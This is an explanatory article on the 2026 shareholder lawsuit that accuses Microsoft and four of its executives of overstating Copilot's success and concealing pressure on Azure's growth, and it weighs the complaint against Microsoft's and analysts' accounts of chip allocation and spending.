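# The Microsoft shareholder dispute over AI claims and Azure growth

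## What Microsoft sells, how it reports it, and how the dispute began

Microsoft is an American technology company, founded in 1975, that sells software, cloud computing, devices and video games. On 12 June 2026 a Michigan pension fund sued the company and four of its executives in federal court in Seattle. The fund alleges that they overstated the success of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and hid how AI was hurting Azure, its cloud business. Microsoft rejects the allegations. Much of the dispute concerns the quarterly results Microsoft published on 28 January 2026 and what investors should have known before then.

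### Azure, Copilot and the chips they share

Azure rents out computing power. A retailer that would rather not own a data centre can run its programs in one of Microsoft's, store its records there, and pay to use AI models on the same machines. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report that listed American companies file with the securities regulator, Azure's revenue depends mainly on consumption: customers pay for what they run. Sales therefore grow when customers run more work, and only as far as Microsoft has machines to run it on. The business is already very large. On its July 2026 results call Microsoft put Azure's revenue for the year just ended above $100 billion. (The growth rate that investors quote belongs to a slightly wider line in the accounts, "Azure and other cloud services", which also takes in the cloud services of GitHub, Microsoft's site for software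 developers, and some healthcare and virtual-desktop products.)

Copilot is the name of a family of Microsoft products. The City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) outlines its history. Microsoft launched Copilot in 2023 using technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later added models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. It gives the basic features away and charges for better ones. The family includes a consumer app, GitHub Copilot for programmers, and versions for doctors and security staff. Most of the dispute concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams.

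Employers buy Microsoft 365 Copilot by the seat, meaning a licence for one user. A seat counts as paid even if the employee never opens the assistant, so the number of seats measures sales rather than use. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of 150 million monthly users across the Copilot family, and three months later the company reported 15 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats. The figures can both be right because the first includes the consumer and coding versions. Pricing has since begun to shift. The investment newsletter techstock01, in *Microsoft*, quotes Nadella on a move to "a seats plus consumption model", in which customers pay for use as well as for the licence.

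Azure and Copilot run on the same hardware, though they look like separate businesses to customers. Modern AI models need GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations at once, and the software around the models needs CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer. Microsoft can rent a GPU to an Azure customer, use it to answer a Copilot user's question, or give it to its own researchers. In January 2026 chips were scarce, which the industry calls a capacity constraint, so Microsoft had to choose among these uses. On that month's results call, chief financial officer Amy Hood explained that the company first covered the growing use of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then the needs of research and product development, and gave Azure the remainder (Microsoft, 2026).

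Microsoft's accounts made the effect of that choice hard to see. Through June 2026, the company reported Azure in its Intelligent Cloud segment and Microsoft 365 Copilot in another, Productivity and Business Processes. If Microsoft moved a thousand GPUs from Azure to Copilot, Azure's growth rate would fall, and any revenue from those GPUs would appear in the other segment. If the GPUs went to research instead, they would earn nothing for now. A lower Azure growth rate can therefore mean either that customers want less or that Microsoft has chosen to use the capacity elsewhere. 杨 (2026) reported in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*, for the Chinese trade site DoNews, that the two businesses have been in a new segment, "Agents and Infra", since October 2026. Microsoft still gives Azure's growth separately.

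### How to read the numbers

Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 (FY26) ran from July 2025 to June 2026, so the results announced in January 2026 were for its second quarter, October to December 2025. The fund's lawyers mistakenly give 30 June 2025 as the end of FY26's first quarter, which ended on 30 September.

Azure's growth rate is the percentage change in its quarterly revenue from the same quarter a year earlier. Microsoft publishes the rate in two forms because it sells in many currencies but reports in dollars. If a German customer pays €100 in both years while the euro rises from $1.05 to $1.15, reported revenue from that customer grows by nearly 10%, even though the customer has bought nothing extra. The constant-currency rate removes this effect by using the previous year's exchange rates, so growth in this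 example is zero.

Guidance is a company's own public forecast, and Microsoft gives its Azure guidance in constant currency. For July to September 2025, Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* shows Azure growing 40% as reported and 39% in constant currency. For October to December, the release that Microsoft (2026) issued on 28 January gives 39% and 38%. Hood's forecast for January to March was 37% to 38%, which should be compared with the 38% and implies a slowdown of at most one point. Press accounts generally compare it with the 39%, which suggests a slowdown of one or two points. Hood also expected exchange rates to add about two points to growth in Intelligent Cloud. If they added the same amount to Azure's growth, her forecast in reported terms was about 39% to 40%, equal to or slightly above the previous quarter's 39%.

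Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last, in this case mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Accountants charge it against profit over the life of the assets. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, so buying $6 billion of servers outright reduces its cash by $6 billion now and its profit by roughly $1 billion a year. Profit can therefore grow while capital spending uses up most of the cash coming in, and something like this happened in the December quarter. Operating income rose 21%. Operations generated $35.8 billion in cash, but Microsoft spent $29.9 billion of it on property and equipment, which left $5.9 billion in free cash flow. Total capital expenditure was $37.5 billion, higher than the cash spent on property and equipment largely because it also counts long leases on data-centre sites. About two-thirds of the total went on short-lived equipment,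 chiefly GPUs and CPUs, and the rest on assets that Microsoft expects to use for fifteen years or more.

### The results of 28 January 2026

Microsoft published the results after the stock market closed. They were good by most ordinary measures, but investors focused on other things. Revenue rose 17% to $81.3 billion, and adjusted earnings of $4.14 a share beat analysts' forecast of $3.91, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's historic plunge* (2026).

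Sources disagree on whether Azure's 39% growth met analysts' expectations. The fund alleges in its complaint that it fell short, whereas Reuters' *Microsoft sued by shareholders over expenses, cloud business, AI* (2026) says it met them. GeekWire's account probably explains the discrepancy. It reports that Azure grew 38% in constant currency, which beat Microsoft's own forecast but missed the "whisper number" of 39.4%, an informal figure that traders had come to expect but Microsoft had never set as a target.

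Capital expenditure was a clearer surprise. It reached $37.5 billion, about 9% above the $34.3 billion analysts had projected and 66% above the year before. Microsoft also reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, a total it was disclosing for the first time, according to the fund. Microsoft 365 had more than 450 million paid commercial seats, so about one in thirty included Copilot. The company instead emphasized that additions of new Copilot seats were up more than 160% from a year earlier.

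Two other items unsettled the market. Microsoft's forecast for Windows and devices was more than $1 billion below analysts' expectations. The company also revealed that OpenAI, which was still losing money, accounted for about 45% (roughly $281 billion) of its contracted backlog. This backlog was the $625 billion of revenue that customers had committed to but Microsoft had not yet earned.

The shares were already falling in after-hours trading while the executives took questions. Keith Weiss of the investment bank Morgan Stanley told them that capital expenditure was growing faster than expected and Azure perhaps a little slower, and that there was an underlying worry about the return on that spending.

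At the close on 28 January a Microsoft share cost $481.63. At the next day's close it cost $433.50, a fall of $48.13, or 10.0%. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the December quarter, gives 7,425,629,076 shares outstanding on 22 January. Multiplying the two,

$48.13 × 7.426 billion ≈ $357 billion,

which is the figure in nearly every headline about the affair. In dollars it was the largest one-day loss in Microsoft's history. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) ranks it second for any company, behind the $593 billion that the chipmaker Nvidia lost in a day in 2025. The sheer size of Microsoft inflates such rankings, of course. As a percentage the fall was the company's steepest since March 2020 and the seventh-steepest since it went public in 1986.

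It is much harder to say how much each piece of news contributed to the fall, because a single day's price change combines their effects. The fund attributes the fall to Azure's growth, the capital expenditure and the number of Copilot seats. GeekWire judged that investors worried most about OpenAI's share of the backlog, which isn't among the fund's reasons. The weak Windows forecast has no obvious connection with anything Microsoft had told investors about AI.

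### The suit and the June headlines

The City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System filed its complaint four and a half months later. The complaint names as defendants Microsoft, Nadella, Hood, Jared Spataro, who was in charge of marketing AI products for the workplace, and Rajesh Jha, who ran the division responsible for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The suit is a securities class action, in which one investor sues on behalf of everyone who bought shares during a stated period, alleging that false statements had pushed up the price. The period here runs from 1 May 2025 to 28 January 2026. The class is only proposed until a judge certifies it.

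The fund is a small investor in Microsoft. It held 2,928 shares when the class period opened, bought another 660 between October and November 2025 for about $342,000, and sold 91. Such a small stake is not unusual, since class actions are meant to let one modest claim represent thousands of others.

The complaint covers investors who *purchased* Microsoft stock during the period, although *Microsoft sued by shareholders over Azure slowdown and AI spending* (2026), The Next Web's report of the case, describes the class as those who "held" it. Someone who bought shares in 2015 and kept them lost money on 29 January but has no claim here. The $357 billion figure measures the loss on every share in existence, most of which did not change hands at an allegedly inflated price, so it is not the sum at stake. The fund has asked for damages in an amount to be proved at trial.

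News of the suit spread over the following week, and the wording became stronger. The Seattle Times stayed closest to the facts. Its article, *Pension fund claims Microsoft duped investors about AI growth* (Halverson, 2026), noted that the shares were by then down almost 17% for the year. Windows Central's headline, *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026), described more than one plaintiff and a broader charge. Three days later, TechRadar published *Microsoft's AI ambitions came with hidden costs* (Udinmwen, 2026) under a page title announcing a "shareholder revolt".

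"Shareholders" in the June coverage refers to one pension fund, its lawyers, and a class of buyers, most of whom had presumably never heard of the case. There was no general revolt among Microsoft's shareholders, who had not voted on the matter or been surveyed about it. They vote on company business at an annual meeting, and the next is due on 8 December 2026. Reuters noted that suits of this kind commonly follow a sudden drop in a share price. Microsoft told reporters that the claims were "without merit" and that it stood by its public statements.

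The headlines are also out of date. "Plateaus" described Azure growth in June, but growth reached 48% in July to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). This later acceleration does not by itself show that Microsoft's 2025 statements to investors were complete.

The shareholders suing Microsoft say it withheld bad news about Copilot, and about the harm Copilot did to Azure, from people buying its shares. Microsoft says that demand exceeded its supply of chips and that it allocated them sensibly. Investment analysts, who have a stake in the share price but not in the verdict, disagree with one another. The dispute is over whether Azure's growth levelled off, whether Copilot was doing worse than investors were told, whether the spending on data centres is paying off, how much the demand depends on OpenAI and Anthropic,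 and whether any gap between Microsoft's statements and the facts could amount to fraud.

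## What the suing shareholders allege

The June 2026 complaint is mainly about Copilot. In it, the City of St. Clair Shores Police and Fire Retirement System accuses Microsoft, Satya Nadella, Amy Hood, Jared Spataro and Rajesh Jha of presenting the assistant as a success when they knew it was in trouble or were reckless about whether it was. The case also involves Azure because the fund alleges that, to repair Copilot, Microsoft had to spend billions of dollars more and take processors away from profitable cloud customers.

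The pension fund suing Microsoft alleges that trouble with AI was holding back a healthy cloud business. Some June headlines gave a different impression. ITPro's *Microsoft sued over performance of Azure business* (2026) presented the suit as one about the state of Azure. Neowin's *Microsoft faces shareholder lawsuit over masking AI costs and slowing Azure growth* reported something close to the reverse of the fund's claim, that Microsoft had overhyped AI to distract shareholders from slowing cloud revenue, and Techzine's *Microsoft sued over Azure reporting* gave a similar account. InvestmentNews' *Pension fund sues Microsoft, says it misled investors over Copilot AI* (2026) kept closer to the complaint. So did *Microsoft Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) on The D&O Diary, a specialist legal blog, which treats the suit as a classic case of "AI washing", or overstating a company's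 AI abilities or prospects to investors.

### What the executives said in 2025

The fund challenges statements from six occasions. The earliest is the results call of 30 April 2025, held the evening before the class period begins. Nadella told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers were using Microsoft 365 Copilot, three times as many as a year before, and that a record number had returned to buy more seats. Hood named Copilot as one of two products raising the average revenue from each Microsoft 365 user.

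On the next call, on 30 July, Nadella spoke of "real momentum". He said customers were adopting Copilot faster than any other new Microsoft 365 suite, and that the quarter had brought the most new seats since the launch. He also cited the share of users who returned from week to week as a sign of heavy use.

At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, Spataro said that 70% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Copilot "in a pretty extensive way", and that it could make work 20% to 30% more efficient. When the interviewer asked how use of Copilot compared with his expectations, Spataro did not quite answer the question, saying instead that it was the fastest-growing product the Microsoft 365 line had ever had.

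On the results call of 29 October, Nadella said that more than 90% of the Fortune 500 used Microsoft 365 Copilot. He said the accounting firm PwC had added 155,000 seats in one quarter, bringing its total to over 200,000, and that Lloyds Banking Group had 30,000 seats, with each employee saving an average of 46 minutes a day. He also praised a new feature, agent mode, which drafts and revises whole documents, and said that outside benchmarks ranked it "best-in-class". He promised to raise Microsoft's AI capacity by over 80% within the year and roughly double its data-centre footprint within two years.

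The list ends with statements from two December events. Jha told a UBS conference on 2 December that daily engagement with Copilot had more than doubled in each of two successive quarters. Asked about Google's rival assistant, Gemini, he argued that competing tools could reach a customer's emails and documents only through narrow connections, whereas Copilot worked from inside them. He said some customers had compared the two approaches side by side and found a large and widening gap. At the annual shareholder meeting on 5 December, a Copilot product director said the assistant could both access and understand users' work data. Nadella told the same meeting that Microsoft's cloud infrastructure was already "at scale" and growing quickly.

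The fund alleges that the statements misled investors because of what the executives left out. It does not say that any of these figures was invented, and it does not dispute that PwC bought its seats or that the Copilot family had as many users as Nadella claimed.

Copilot's seat numbers give that argument some force. During 2025 the executives gave growth rates, the names of large customers and totals for the whole Copilot family, nearly all of which suggested growth. According to the fund, they did not say how many Microsoft 365 Copilot seats had been sold. The other figures are hard to put in proportion without that total. A Fortune 500 company counts towards Nadella's 90% whether it has bought seats for fifty employees or for fifty thousand. The 90% was therefore compatible with the one seat in thirty that emerged in January, but an investor who had heard only the 90% could easily have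 imagined much wider adoption.

### The four facts the fund says Microsoft hid

Paragraph 42 of the complaint sets out what the fund thinks the executives should have added. It begins with alleged problems with Copilot's brand positioning, user experience, usage, data siloing, computing capacity, organization and interoperability. In plainer terms, the fund alleges that customers found the various Copilots awkward and could not tell them apart, and that employees left seats unused. It also alleges that the assistant lacked computing power and struggled with company data scattered across separate systems, and that Microsoft had divided the work among teams whose products did not fit together.

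The fund also alleges that Microsoft's own flagship AI model ranked well below competitors on several benchmark tests. This is the weakest of the four allegations. The fund names neither the model nor the tests, and its wording closely follows a sentence in a February 2026 Wall Street Journal article. That article described the model's standing at the time of publication, not in the months when the executives were speaking. A poor ranking also doesn't contradict Nadella's "best-in-class" claim, because he was talking about an Office feature, and Copilot ran largely on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A weak in-house model matters more for Microsoft's costs and its dependence on those suppliers.

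The fund also alleges that Microsoft needed to raise its capital expenditure by billions of dollars and divert GPUs and CPUs from Azure customers, both to make Copilot more competitive and to expand its AI research. Investors had heard in October that capacity was growing fast, but the fund says they were not told that Copilot and the researchers would get it first.

Finally, the fund alleges that Microsoft had failed to turn a significant percentage of its commercial Microsoft 365 users into paying Copilot subscribers and that Copilot was losing market share to rivals at an increasing rate.

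The shareholders allege that Copilot was a weak product and Microsoft's own model could not fix it, so customers held back or went elsewhere. In their account, Microsoft responded by giving Copilot and AI research more money and chips. This left fewer chips for Azure, whose growth slowed, while spending on new equipment rose. When investors learned of the slowdown, the spending and the small number of Copilot seats on the same evening, the share price fell.

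The complaint orders the steps slightly differently, presenting the poor sales as a result of the other three facts, including the diversion of chips to Copilot. That is odd, because extra chips ought to have made Copilot better and easier to sell. The story makes more sense if weak demand came first and Microsoft diverted the chips in response.

The fund quotes one passage from the Journal that is hard to square with the rest of the story. The newspaper reported that a shortage of computing power had hampered the training of Microsoft's own models, because the company was reserving server time for OpenAI and other Azure customers. In that account Microsoft put Azure's customers ahead of its own research, whereas Hood said in January that Azure received what was left. Both accounts could be true, for different months or different kinds of chip, but the fund does not try to reconcile them.

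The fund argues that Microsoft had a duty to disclose these problems in its regular filings as well as on calls. It cites two US Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect revenue or income materially, and Item 105 requires them to explain the main risks of owning their shares. Microsoft's filings did warn that ineffective AI development could lead to products that did not work as intended, but the fund says this described as a possibility something that had already happened to Copilot.

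### What the fund does not say about Azure

The fund cites Microsoft's reported Azure growth of 33%, 39% and 40% for the three quarters covered by the challenged earnings calls, and does not dispute those figures. It also does not claim that Microsoft reported false revenue for Azure.

Those figures fit poorly with summaries of the case as the hiding of a slowdown, because Azure's latest reported growth was higher each time Nadella and Hood spoke in April, July and October 2025. The first dip, from 40% to 39%, came in the December quarter, and Microsoft reported it on the usual schedule. Of the six occasions, only the October call and the two December appearances fell inside that quarter. Neowin's phrase "slowing cloud revenue" is even less accurate, since Intelligent Cloud segment revenue rose from $26.8 billion to $30.9 billion across the April, July and October reports.

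The fund alleges that Microsoft concealed the pressure that would later slow Azure's growth. That pressure is harder to date than a quarterly result, and the fund does not say when Microsoft decided to move chips away from Azure or when the executives first saw that they would have to. If Microsoft made the decision in the autumn, it cannot have made the April statements misleading, though the alleged defects in Copilot might have.

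OpenAI is less prominent in the complaint than in some of the coverage, and none of the four facts in paragraph 42 is about it. The fund does quote Nadella's praise for the partnership, and it notes that critics find such deals circular because Microsoft invests in AI developers that then commit to buying its cloud services. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Investor Sues Over AI Expenditures, Copilot Struggles* (2026) mentions OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft in its opening sentence, and Okemwa's article appeared in search results with a headline saying that Microsoft had inflated the partnership.

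### How the truth emerged, on the fund's account

This part of the case centres on Microsoft's results of 28 January. Besides the slower Azure growth and the 15 million seats, the fund points to capital expenditure of $72.4 billion in six months, compared with $88.2 billion in the whole of the previous fiscal year. It says the seat total was well below analysts' estimates but does not give an estimate. Its account then covers another four and a half months.

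| Date in 2026 | Event cited by the fund |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Microsoft reports slower Azure growth, higher capital expenditure and 15 million paid Copilot seats |
| 3 February | The Wall Street Journal reports frustrated Copilot users and a loss of ground to Gemini |
| 5 February | The share price falls below $393 |
| 11 February | Analysts at Melius Research link Copilot's troubles to Azure's |
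| 17 March | The Journal reports that Microsoft is reorganizing its teams to unify the consumer and commercial Copilots |
| 20 March | The share price reaches a low of $380, about 30% below its peak in the class period |
| 29 April | Hood raises planned capital expenditure for calendar 2026 to $190 billion, $37 billion above analysts' expectations |
| 2 June | Mat McBride, a Microsoft finance executive, says the company has been improving Copilot rapidly and has added 625 features |
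| June | First Page Sage, a marketing firm, puts Copilot's share of the chatbot market at 8.7%, down from 14.3% a year earlier |

Only the January results fall within the class period, which ends on the day they were released. The February and March reports matter because they offer an explanation for the low number of seats, and because the Journal's survey evidence goes back to July 2025. The later entries are less useful. Hood's April figure was a spending plan, and companies can raise such plans because demand is strong or because a product needs repair. McBride, asked about the perception that Copilot disappointed its users, replied that the product was very different from what it had been ninety days earlier. That suggests there was room for improvement but does not show what anyone knew in 2025.

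The First Page Sage figures rank Copilot among general chatbots, where it fell from second place to fourth, but the fund's main complaint about sales concerns a paid assistant inside office software. A product can also lose share while gaining users if its market is growing fast enough.

### What the executives allegedly knew

To prove fraud, the fund must show that the statements were misleading and that the speakers knew this or were reckless about it, a requirement called scienter. Much of its argument for scienter is general. It alleges that the four executives held senior posts, had access to internal information, controlled what Microsoft published and spoke to investors as authorities on Copilot. The fund adds that McBride, in his June interview, described top management as closely involved in planning the AI data centres.

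The general argument is fairly persuasive on one point. Nadella and Spataro both boasted of record seat additions, so it is hard to believe that Microsoft's leaders did not know roughly how many seats they had sold. It is much less clear what they knew about customers' reasons for not buying, or about the coming shortage of chips for Azure.

The most specific evidence is an email that Nadella sent to Jha around early 2025, according to people who described it to the Journal. They said Nadella wrote in frustration after he asked the corporate version of Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser for help with a public web page and it could not do the task. If the report is right, the chief executive had personally run into one of the faults on the fund's list before the class period or near its start, and had told the executive in charge of the product. The email concerns a single incident involving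 how well the versions of Copilot worked together, and as reported, it does not mention sales, market share or Azure.

The fund cites Nadella's sale of more than $75 million in Microsoft shares, at prices above $500, as evidence of motive. It calls the sales suspicious because they exceeded his sales in each of the three years before the class period and because the share price later fell so far. It cites no sales by Hood, Spataro or Jha.

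The complaint omits much about those sales. Parameter's *Microsoft MSFT Stock CEO's Strategic $75M Sale Sparks Investor Interest* dates them to 3 September 2025 and reports that Nadella made them under a trading plan adopted on 7 March, almost eight weeks before the class period began. Such plans, called 10b5-1 plans after the SEC rule that governs them, set the terms of sales in advance so that executives cannot use inside knowledge to time them. PortfolioSavvy's *Satya Nadella* (2025), a copy of a regulatory filing, also records a sale under such a plan, along with shares that Nadella had just received from a three-year performance award.

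TipRanks' *MSFT Insider Trade Alert CEO Satya Nadella Sells $75M in Stock* gives the quantities. Nadella received 308,870 shares, gave up 122,362, apparently to cover tax, and sold 149,205. On those figures,

308,870 − 122,362 − 149,205 = 37,303,

so he came out of the week with about 37,000 more Microsoft shares than he had before. He still directly owned stock worth about $402 million. That is not how one would expect a man to behave who was getting out before bad news. The plan doesn't settle the matter entirely, however. If the email to Jha dates from early 2025, Nadella may already have known of some of Copilot's faults when he adopted it.

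### Where the evidence comes from

The fund's lawyers say that, apart from the fund's own dealings, they relied on an investigation that included regulatory filings, press releases, analysts' reports and news coverage. They present no internal documents and no witnesses of their own from inside Microsoft. The employees who criticize Copilot in the complaint spoke to the Journal, and the account of the email comes from a newspaper that cited people familiar with it. The lawyers say they expect to find substantial further evidence in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material.

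Later filings have added parties but little evidence about Copilot. On 30 June, shareholder Eric Anderson brought a derivative suit, in which an investor sues a company's leaders on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), filed for Anderson, names the same four executives and ten other directors. It repeats the pension fund's four allegations almost word for word and relies on the same newspaper articles, so it should not count as independent support for them. It mainly adds a claim that Microsoft broke copyright law in developing its AI and misled shareholders about it. It also argues that the directors share responsibility, quoting Microsoft's statements to shareholders that the board directly oversees the risks of the company's AI strategy. Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On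 AI Strategy* reports a similar shareholder suit, which also combines copyright allegations with the claim that Microsoft had fallen behind other AI developers.

South Korea's National Pension Service has replaced the Michigan fund as lead plaintiff, and its law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow, became lead counsel on 8 September. *In re Microsoft Corporation Securities Litigation* (2026), the firm's summary of the renamed case, repeats the June complaint's class period and its allegations that Copilot was struggling, sales were weak, and Microsoft took computing power from Azure to support Copilot.

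## How Microsoft and investment analysts explain the same results

Microsoft and the pension fund suing it both say that Azure could have sold more computing power than it had, and that Copilot and Microsoft's researchers received chips that Azure's customers would have paid for. The fund says Copilot was failing and Microsoft was trying to rescue it. Microsoft says Copilot use was growing, and that dividing the chips this way will earn more over the years than higher Azure growth would have earned in one quarter.

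Microsoft has said very little about the suit itself. It did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment on 15 June, the first working day after the filing. A spokesperson told Halverson that the company would "vigorously defend itself in court", but gave no reasons for rejecting the allegations. Those reasons come from Microsoft's quarterly results calls. The company was already giving its explanation in October 2025, more than seven months before the fund sued, so it did not devise it as a legal defence.

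### Why Azure gets what is left

On the call of 29 October 2025, Amy Hood forecast that Azure's growth would slow to about 37% in constant currency in the next quarter. She said that demand far exceeded capacity and that some of the new machines had to replace worn-out servers. She had expected the shortage to be over already. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," she said, according to the transcript published by Microsoft (2025).

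Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked how much revenue the shortage was costing. Hood would not give a figure but said Azure "probably does bear most of the revenue impact". She ranked Microsoft's own applications and researchers ahead of Azure, much as she would in January.

That answer weakens the fund's claim that investors were not told of these priorities, because Hood described them in reply to a direct question three months before the share price fell. But people who bought shares between May and late October 2025 had not heard that answer when they bought. Hood also spoke of growing demand for Copilot without mentioning a need to repair it.

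In January 2026, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, suggested that investors treat her Azure forecast as an "allocated capacity guide", meaning that it reflected how much computing power Microsoft had decided to give Azure. She estimated that Azure's growth would have exceeded 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous six months. Azure's growth in the December quarter was one percentage point higher than she had forecast. According to Microsoft's transcript, she attributed this to efficiency gains that let the company give Azure some extra capacity.

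Satya Nadella gave the commercial argument for holding chips back from Azure. He said on the January call that winning Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot customers matters, as well as winning Azure customers. While chips are scarce, he wanted to allocate them to get the mix of customers with the highest lifetime value, roughly the profit a company expects from a customer for as long as the customer stays, rather than "maximize just one business".

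Microsoft's accounts make this somewhat plausible. In the December quarter, the segment containing Microsoft 365 turned 60% of its revenue into operating profit, compared with 42% for the segment containing Azure. But that profit presumably comes much more from long-established Office subscriptions than from Copilot, and Hood said that growing use of Copilot was reducing the segment's gains in gross margin. GPUs used for Copilot may therefore earn far less than the segment's average suggests.

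The case for using computing power for research is harder to check, because any return appears in the accounts only indirectly, when a better product sells more. Nadella described computing power as a form of research spending, and Hood had said in October that giving more of it to the company's AI specialists was already improving products in use.

Microsoft also turns some Azure business away. On the October 2025 call, Kash Rangan of Goldman Sachs asked about talk that another cloud company had taken business that was rightfully Microsoft's. Nadella replied that some demand was too concentrated in one customer, one location or one type of equipment. He wanted customers who would also buy storage and ordinary computing, and said he always felt better the day after Microsoft refused an unsuitable order.

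Nadella was blunter a year later. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, quotes him rejecting reliance on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" for a few quarters of growth. "That's not a business, as far as I'm concerned," he said, though he would still take large orders at the right price. This principle is in tension with Microsoft's own order book, because the company had announced a further $250 billion commitment from OpenAI the day before Rangan asked his question.

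### How growth can speed up during a shortage

Hood has extended her estimate of how long the shortage will last. In October 2025 she expected it to continue until at least June 2026. In April 2026, according to Microsoft's transcript, she expected it to last at least through the end of the year and the pressure between Azure and the company's own applications to persist. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, quotes her in October 2026: "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Yet Azure's growth had risen to 43% in the June quarter and, according to Microsoft's results release, *FY27 Q1*, to 48% in the September quarter.

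Azure can grow while it is short of capacity, because a company that sells everything it can supply grows as fast as its supply does. On the July call, Hood said Microsoft had got more work out of its existing CPUs and GPUs and had brought new ones into service sooner. In its largest regions, it had cut the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use by nearly half over the fiscal year. Copilot's systems were handling four times as much work on existing equipment as at the start of the year. Customers bought the additional Azure capacity within the quarter, she said, and spot-market prices for computing power also suggested that it was scarce.

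According to Microsoft's July transcript, Hood said that Azure's figure had also benefited from GitHub Copilot, which began charging by usage in June and whose revenue counts towards the Azure line. Some of the acceleration therefore came from one of Microsoft's own applications. "Azure" and "our own products" overlap in the accounts more than the talk of sharing chips between them implies.

Mat McBride explained Microsoft's view of demand more fully at an Evercore conference on 2 June 2026. He had told an earlier investor event, Microsoft's *Wells Fargo TMT Summit* (2024), that his world was "all about capital allocation". According to Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT) 2026 Evercore Global TMT Conference summary* (2026), corporate technology chiefs were moving money from other budgets into AI. The rising cost of running their own servers was also pushing companies towards the cloud, and AI projects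 and ordinary modernization tended to go together. That helps explain why Azure might be short of CPUs as well as GPUs, but it doesn't help in judging how Microsoft divides the capacity it has.

That would require outsiders to know how much capacity goes to each use. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, noted in July that officials had given no new figure for how capacity is split between Microsoft's own applications and its biggest Azure customers. Investors can see Azure's growth rate and the number of new data centres, but they largely depend on what Hood tells them about how the chips are divided.

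### The analysts who accept the shortage

Most Wall Street analysts kept recommending the shares. About a week after the January fall, 60 of the 64 analysts in a FactSet poll rated Microsoft a Buy or the equivalent and the other four rated it a Hold, according to *Microsoft Stock Gets a Rare Downgrade* in Barron's. Analysts seldom tell clients to sell shares in a company this large, so their reasons are more informative than the number of Buy ratings.

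The simplest reason was that analysts believed Hood. Tunguz, in *281b from one customer*, argues that Azure's growth slipped in the December quarter because Microsoft ran out of capacity to sell, and that demand had not softened. The technology research firm Creative Strategies, in *FY26 Q2*, similarly attributes the slower growth to the timing of new capacity and says customers were as interested as ever. Both may well have been right, but they cite management's statements about the shortage as evidence, so at that stage they were repeating Microsoft's account more than testing it.

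Before the April results, the Wall Street firm Evercore ISI predicted that Azure's growth would pass 40% in the second half of 2026 as capacity arrived. It thought the wait helped explain why Microsoft's shares had lost a quarter of their value in six months. According to AllMind, a financial news service, Evercore also estimated that Microsoft 365 E7, a new bundle that includes Copilot, could add about 2.4% to 2.5%, or roughly $2.5 billion, to Microsoft 365's commercial cloud revenue in fiscal 2028.

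TD Cowen took a similar view after the April results. According to AllMind's *TD Cowen reiterates Buy on Microsoft stock, cites Azure growth*, the reasons to expect faster growth in late 2026 included new Azure capacity, quicker progress at Microsoft's large Fairwater data centres and a new workload from Anthropic. Copilot sales had also improved.

Both firms were right about the direction, but Evercore was too cautious about the timing. Azure's growth reached 43% in the June quarter, before the second half of the year had begun, beating analysts' average forecast of 39.6%, according to Futurum's *Microsoft Q4 FY 2026*. Microsoft's shares rose 9% on the news (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth*, 2026). In October Microsoft gave Azure's exact quarterly revenue for the first time. It was $33.17 billion, above the forecast of $32.32 billion, even though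 some outside suppliers had delivered capacity late (Wheatley, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, 2026).

Microsoft sold the new capacity as it became available. This is good evidence of a shortage in mid-2026, because the new machines would have stood idle if customers had been losing interest. It is weaker evidence about late 2025, because demand could have strengthened in between.

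Even if there is a shortage, Microsoft's decision to keep so many chips for itself is open to question. Futurum, another research firm, concluded in July that demand was no longer the main question, and asked instead how efficiently Microsoft could turn limited capacity into lasting profit.

Creative Strategies' *Microsoft’s AI Capex Is Buying the Enterprise Agent Stack* defines success more specifically. Customers would have to pay more per user for Microsoft's software, spend more on usage charges, and buy more of its data and security products as a result. The firm takes growing backlogs at Amazon and Google as evidence that demand for AI computing is real across the industry. It argues that backlog and Azure's growth cannot show whether the chips Microsoft keeps for its own products are worth keeping. This seems right, since high Azure growth could mean that Microsoft had given those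 products a smaller share of its chips.

### The analysts who doubt the strategy

Some analysts responded to the same shortage by lowering their ratings. Brad Reback of the investment bank Stifel was the first of two to do so in early February 2026. Barron's reports that he cited "well-documented Azure supply issues" and Microsoft's position against competitors in AI. Customers who cannot get computing power from Microsoft can turn to Google instead. Reback agreed with Hood that Azure lacked capacity but, unlike the supporters, took this as a reason to expect less from the shares.

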